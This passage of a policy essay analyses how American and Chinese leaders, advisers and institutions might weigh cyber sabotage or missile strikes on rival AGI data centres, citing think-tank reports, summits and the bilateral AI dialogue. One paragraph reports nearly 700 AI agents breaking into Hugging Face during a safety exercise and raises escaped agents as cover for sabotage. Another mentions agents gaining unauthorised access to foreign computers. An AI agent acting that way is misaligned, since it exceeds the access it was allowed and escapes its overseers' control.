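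*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it could survive the transition to AGI whoever got there first. The strategy would not try to win the race or slow it down. Burdette and Demelash similarly recommend spreading AI work across many protected data centers. Such protection conflicts with MAIM, which works only if each side can still disable the other's projects. Building the defenses also takes years, and a rival might treat their completion as a deadline for a preventive strike, as Israel did when Iran was preparing its underground enrichment site at Fordow.

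### The proposal to prepare for strikes on China

In August 2026, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, brought the idea of strikes on Chinese data centers into the American policy debate with a report for CNAS. He formally recommended that the US government run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also wrote that if China had AGI or was close to it, Washington should consider extreme measures, including preventive strikes on the data centers that train and run it. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, presents the report as a proposal to attack, which goes further than Stokes's formal recommendation.

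Stokes divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. A strike to stop China from reaching AGI first would belong to the second phase. Burdette and Demelash consider an attack to prevent a monopoly, as this would be, less likely than an attack to preserve one. Such a strike would also require a Chinese breakthrough, because American companies were months ahead when Stokes wrote. Stokes admits that the phases may blur together if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived.

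Some of Stokes's other points weaken the case for a strike. He writes that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but that it is not yet the central goal of China's AI community and may never be, whereas it is the central goal in Silicon Valley. He also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI. If this worked, the United States could catch up without a war, although Stokes notes that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organized to steal technology.

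William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it reckless to bomb data centers over how China might use them in the future, because it could start a war between two nuclear powers. Stokes acknowledges the risk of general war and wants the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to work out what intelligence would be needed to justify an attack.

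In *Infinite Potential*, a RAND exercise on a similar problem, participants received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that an American company claimed to have already reached AGI and wanted government support. The participants emphasized that the government needed to better understand advanced AI both abroad and at home, where it would have to depend on private companies for much of the information.

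## How American and Chinese politics might filter preventive action over AGI

Intelligence like the reports in the RAND exercise would have to pass four filters before a government attacked. The leader would have to believe that AGI was near and decisive. Advisers and agencies would tell the leader what an attack could achieve, others might have to approve it, and somebody at home would bear the consequences.

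This section considers how American and Chinese politics might filter two very different actions: a covert cyberattack that corrupts a rival's training run or shuts down a data center's cooling, and a missile strike that destroys the building. As far as the public knows, no leader has yet had to decide whether to take either. Statements, laws and appointments are public, but we can only infer how they would affect a decision to attack.

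### What Trump and Xi say about AGI

Trump talks as if the AI race will have one winner. On November 20, 2026, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for all AI, so the remark doesn't show that he expects AGI soon. He also said that the United States was well ahead, and that he wanted moderate safety rules but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

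Trump's trade policy looks more like commercial competition than a fight for survival. His administration licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that he has also suggested China could buy the more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. A president who thought Chinese AGI would leave his country defenseless would be unlikely to plan to sell China the means to build it. But on November 16 his Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centers in other countries. In the previous section's example, a leader chose a strike only if he thought losing the race would be as bad as nuclear war. Trump's chip policy does not imply that he believes this, though his slogan implies something close to it.

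Xi Jinping has said less. China's 2017 AI plan aimed for world leadership by 2030, and in April 2023 the Politburo called for attention both to developing AGI and to its risks. But the government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and companies use AI, but no date for AGI. This fits Stokes's judgment that AGI is a rising priority in Beijing but not the central one.

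Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on November 19 that the two countries should make sure AI always remains under human control. After Trump claimed in September that Xi liked the term "super intelligence", the Chinese foreign ministry, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, said only that it respected the American wording. These statements don't show whether Xi privately thinks AGI is close or would be decisive.

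Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators say that Washington fears losing its lead and that more chip restrictions will only make China self-sufficient sooner. If Xi agrees, he has a reason to wait. But state media repeat what the leadership wants the public to hear, so their coverage may not reflect what he believes.

Burdette and Demelash consider an attack more likely if a country already has AGI and wants to remain the only one. For now, that country is more likely to be the United States, because it has the lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Beijing would be more tempted to attack if it lost that belief.

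### Who informs the two leaders

Trump's officials disagree about how hard to press China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he is frustrated that Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department has been slow to restrict some chip exports. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Theft could shorten the American lead and so strengthen the case for preventive action, but bombing a data center would not deprive China of a stolen model if it had copies elsewhere.

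On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that it was voluntary and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. Five days later, according to Gizmodo, he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force. Neither step creates a legal obstacle to an attack. In his two roles, Clayton could combine intelligence about China with what American companies know, but those companies could also gain more influence over what the president hears.

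AI developers can cite the Chinese threat to argue against regulation, while chipmakers want Chinese customers. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive and an ally of Trump, attended the summits in Beijing in May and Washington in September. The administration tightened its chip rules in the same month that Huang resigned, although the timing doesn't prove a connection. Both kinds of company would have reason to oppose a missile strike, because China could retaliate against their data centers or suppliers.

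The industry doesn't agree about superintelligence either. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is now Meta's chief AI officer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that, in an essay on November 22, he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly superior AI. If a president asked the leading companies how close AGI was and how dangerous it would be, they would give conflicting answers.

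Less is known about the advice Xi receives. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who reportedly heads the Party commission that directs science and technology policy, warned publicly in January 2025 against disorderly international competition in AI. The computer scientist Zheng Nanning lectured at a Politburo study session on AI that April. In 2024, Xi also wrote a friendly letter to Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist who has warned about AI's dangers. These contacts show that Xi has heard from people who take the risks seriously, but not what he concluded.

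Xi has fewer people to consult on military matters. The only other member of the Central Military Commission, Zhang Shengmin, rose as a political officer and disciplinary investigator. The security scholar James Char doesn't expect Xi to fill the empty seats before the Party Congress in late 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026).

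### Who must approve and who pays

An American president could order a cyberattack or a missile strike on China without a vote in Congress, and he would have to tell only some members about the cyberattack. The missile strike is much closer to what even the Justice Department would call a war, because many Americans could die. His lawyers would have more trouble justifying the strike, but they could not stop him from ordering it.

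When Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, they will be able to hold hearings and refuse funding. Some also want to restrict AI itself. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Trump could veto such a law. If it took effect anyway and China accepted no similar limits, the American lead would shrink, which could make preventive action more attractive to officials who fear China. Limits that both countries accepted would make it less attractive.

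In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. This concern wouldn't necessarily lead them to support an attack on a Chinese data center. They might fear Chinese AGI, or they might be just as suspicious of the American companies that an attack would help.

In China, Xi could order a cyberattack or a missile strike on the United States as chairman of the Central Military Commission. The PLA's Cyberspace Force answers to the commission, and the Ministry of State Security also runs hacking operations. Xi would probably discuss a missile strike with other top leaders, but no known rule requires him to win a vote.

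| Filter | Covert cyberattack | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, United States | A fear of losing the lead could be enough | The president must think losing it is about as bad as nuclear war |
| Belief, China | A fear of an American monopoly could be enough | Xi must think the monopoly is about as bad as nuclear war |
| Advice, United States | Agencies can present it as cheap and deniable | Officers and companies would probably warn of retaliation |
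| Advice, China | Few people could question the plan | The purge has removed generals who might have objected |
| Approval, United States | President, with notice to some members of Congress | President in practice, although the legal case for a vote is strong |
| Approval, China | Xi | Xi, probably after discussion with other leaders |
| Costs at home, United States | Small unless the rival retaliates | Deaths, lost trade and a market collapse, even without nuclear war |
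| Costs at home, China | Small unless the rival retaliates | Similar losses, and a possible threat to Xi's position |

The two rows on approval are based on known rules and institutions, except for the guess about Xi's discussions. The other rows are inferences, and they suggest that regime type affects the decision to launch the cyberattack less than one might expect, because neither leader needs public consent for it.

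### Does secrecy let leaders escape domestic checks?

If an attack stays secret, voters cannot punish the leader who ordered it, and Congress cannot openly debate it. Even if the attack is exposed, the leader may suffer little political harm. In June 2012, journalists reported that President Obama had ordered the Stuxnet attacks on Iran, continuing an operation begun under George W. Bush. Republicans complained mainly about the leaks, and voters re-elected Obama five months later.

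The victim of a covert attack may also help keep it secret. Carson (2018) argues in *Secret Wars* that rival governments sometimes conceal each other's covert operations so that neither comes under public pressure to escalate. During the Korean War, Washington knew that Soviet pilots were secretly fighting American ones but said nothing. Syria's silence after the al-Kibar raid had a similar effect. A Chinese or American leader might likewise prefer to repair the damage from a sabotaged training run quietly.

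But one cyberattack would probably delay an AI program by only weeks or months. Suppose a government needs ten operations to hold its rival back for several years, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of exposure. The chance that at least one becomes public is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

A long campaign is hard to hide and requires the continued cooperation of people who might object or leak. The rival can also retaliate without publishing its evidence of the campaign. If hospitals or banks then stopped working, voters would suffer the consequences of a decision they had never known about.

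In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, according to VOA. A government could now blame sabotage on an escaped AI agent, and a real accident could be mistaken for sabotage.

Secrecy seems to let leaders avoid most checks on a first, limited attack, but not the consequences of a campaign. This matters more in the United States than in China, where Xi faces few formal checks.

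### Would China be more likely to strike or to misjudge?

Weeks found that dictators whom insiders cannot punish start more militarized disputes, and China has moved toward that kind of rule. Xi is 73 and has no obvious successor, so he might conclude that he has to deal with an American lead in AGI himself. But studies of leaders' ages are little help in predicting what one leader will do.

Xi's personalist rule is a stronger reason to expect sabotage than a missile strike. Personalist leaders are dangerous partly because other people suffer most of the harm from their wars. But if a missile strike led to nuclear war, Xi would lose his country and possibly his life. He could expect to avoid most of the consequences of a cyberattack.

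Bad information could push a leader toward an attack or away from one. In the two-period example, advisers slightly exaggerated the chance of winning an immediate war. War then appeared to be worth 145 and peace 140, so the leader attacked. If frightened scientists also exaggerate their own program's progress, the country's later chance of winning appears to be 0.40 instead of 0.30. Peace then appears to be worth 150, and the leader waits.

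Subordinates who want to please Xi could make him complacent by exaggerating the progress of China's AI industry, or reckless by exaggerating what its cyber forces can do. The danger would be greatest if officers promised him an easy success while scientists truthfully reported that China was falling behind.

Misjudgment is currently the better-supported worry. The purge has removed people who could have corrected Xi, whereas China hasn't fought a full-scale war under him. But that restraint is weak evidence about the future, because he has not yet had to choose between attacking and accepting what he believed would be a permanent American advantage.

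### Does the Iran war restrain Washington?

The war with Iran gave American politicians new evidence of the political damage a failed promise of quick victory can do. In September, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, described Iran as the administration's main national security issue. A president who wanted to attack China would have to explain why a war against a far stronger opponent would go better.

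War weariness may not restrain Trump as much as this suggests. He cannot run again, so voters would punish other Republicans at the next election, and leaders in their final term appear to start more disputes. He might also distrust whoever succeeds him in January 2029. Vice President Vance, who may run in 2028, has more reason to advise caution.

Voters also seem to have objected more to the war's length and losses than to its preventive purpose, so they might accept an attack that looked likely to be short and bring few losses. Obama carried out cyberattacks on Iran while many Americans were tired of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Similarly, the Iran war could make a missile strike on a Chinese data center less likely and sabotage more likely. The danger of nuclear war would restrain an open attack more than memories of the Iran war would, and those memories will fade if AGI takes many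 years.

### Taiwan as the occasion

A crisis over Taiwan could weaken several filters at once. In May 2026, Xi warned Trump that the dispute over the island could lead to conflict, according to The Standard's *Trump lauds biggest summit as Xi talks tackle trade Iran* (2026). In November, Xi urged the United States to do the right thing, and Trump answered that he did not support Taiwanese independence. The connection to AGI is an inference, since neither leader has publicly described Taiwan as a way to stop the other's AI program.

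American AI companies depend on advanced chips made in Taiwan. A Chinese blockade of the island would slow their progress without any attack on a data center. Chinese developers would also suffer, but export controls have already cut them off from many of these chips. A Chinese leader who feared American AGI would have another reason to act against Taiwan, in a dispute that already mattered to him. That reason would weaken as factories elsewhere made more of the chips.

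If the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, American leaders could treat Chinese data centers as ordinary military targets. They would no longer have to persuade Congress or the public to start a war over a forecast about AI. In 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear sites but kept open the option of striking them if fighting broke out for other reasons. Historians might find it hard to tell whether fear of AGI had caused an attack on data centers or merely added targets to a war over Taiwan.

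A Taiwan crisis could also make both leaders more careful, because either could expect an attack on AI facilities to turn a blockade into a much larger war. The disruption from the purge gives Xi another reason to wait.

### The AI dialogue

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, though not about preventive attacks. They held the first session in September during trade negotiations in the United States, China's commerce ministry said (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the governments announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls the talks a dialogue on risks and benefits, while the White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz,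 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the talks should prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides compare how they test advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the countries' differences. After the Shenzhen summit, he said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the summit included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Even a well-enforced rule would not stop a preventive attack, because a human leader would order it.

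The next session was due on November 27, according to the Taiwanese newspaper *United Daily News*. By December 3, neither government appeared to have published a result.

The incident channel could still help the two governments tell an accident from an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent's unauthorized access to computers in the other country would be a likely reason to use it. Each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. But a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to lie about it.

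The talks may also give leaders better information. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argue the talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Learning that a rival is further from AGI than feared would weaken the case for an attack, although learning its vulnerabilities could make an attack easier to plan.

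### Political calendars

| Date | Event | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| December 14–15, 2026 | G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi are due to meet | A reason for both to avoid a confrontation beforehand |
| January 2027 | Democrats take control of Congress, and the trade truce is due to expire on January 10 | More scrutiny of Trump, and possibly more friction with China |
| Late 2027 | Party Congress, with a fourth term for Xi expected | Pressure to avoid a visible failure, then perhaps new military advisers |
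| January 2028 | Presidential election in Taiwan | A possible occasion for a crisis |
| November 2028 | American presidential election | Republican candidates have reason to oppose a costly war |
| January 2029 | Trump's last term ends | A deadline if he distrusts his successor |

The dates are fixed or widely expected, but their effects are inference. Xi has a particular reason to avoid an overt strike before the congress, since a failure could put his expected fourth term in dispute. Afterward he could plan ahead to 2032, which would give China time to catch up but also make him more likely to face the consequences of falling behind.

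Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their relationship may discourage an attack while both are in office, but Trump cannot guarantee to Xi how the next American president would use AGI.
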